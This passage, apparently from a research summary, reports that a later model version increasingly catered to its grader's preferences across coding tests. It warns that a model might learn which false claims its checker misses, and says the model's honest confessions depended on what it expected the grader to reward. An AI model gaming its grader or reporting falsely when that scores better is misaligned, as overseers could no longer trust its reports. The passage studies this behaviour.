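The later version favored the grader's preference much more strongly. The tendency also grew on average across 14 coding tests in which the conflict was over harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, though the strength of the trend varied by test.

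None of these tests involved checking facts, and the models had not gone through the safety training that OpenAI's released models receive. But if the tendency extends to factual questions, a model could learn which false claims its checker misses, even when truth has its own reward. The results are more encouraging for confessions, since the later version was mostly honest when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. However, its honesty seems to have depended on what it had learned about the grader, and might not last when the model predicted that a false report would score better.
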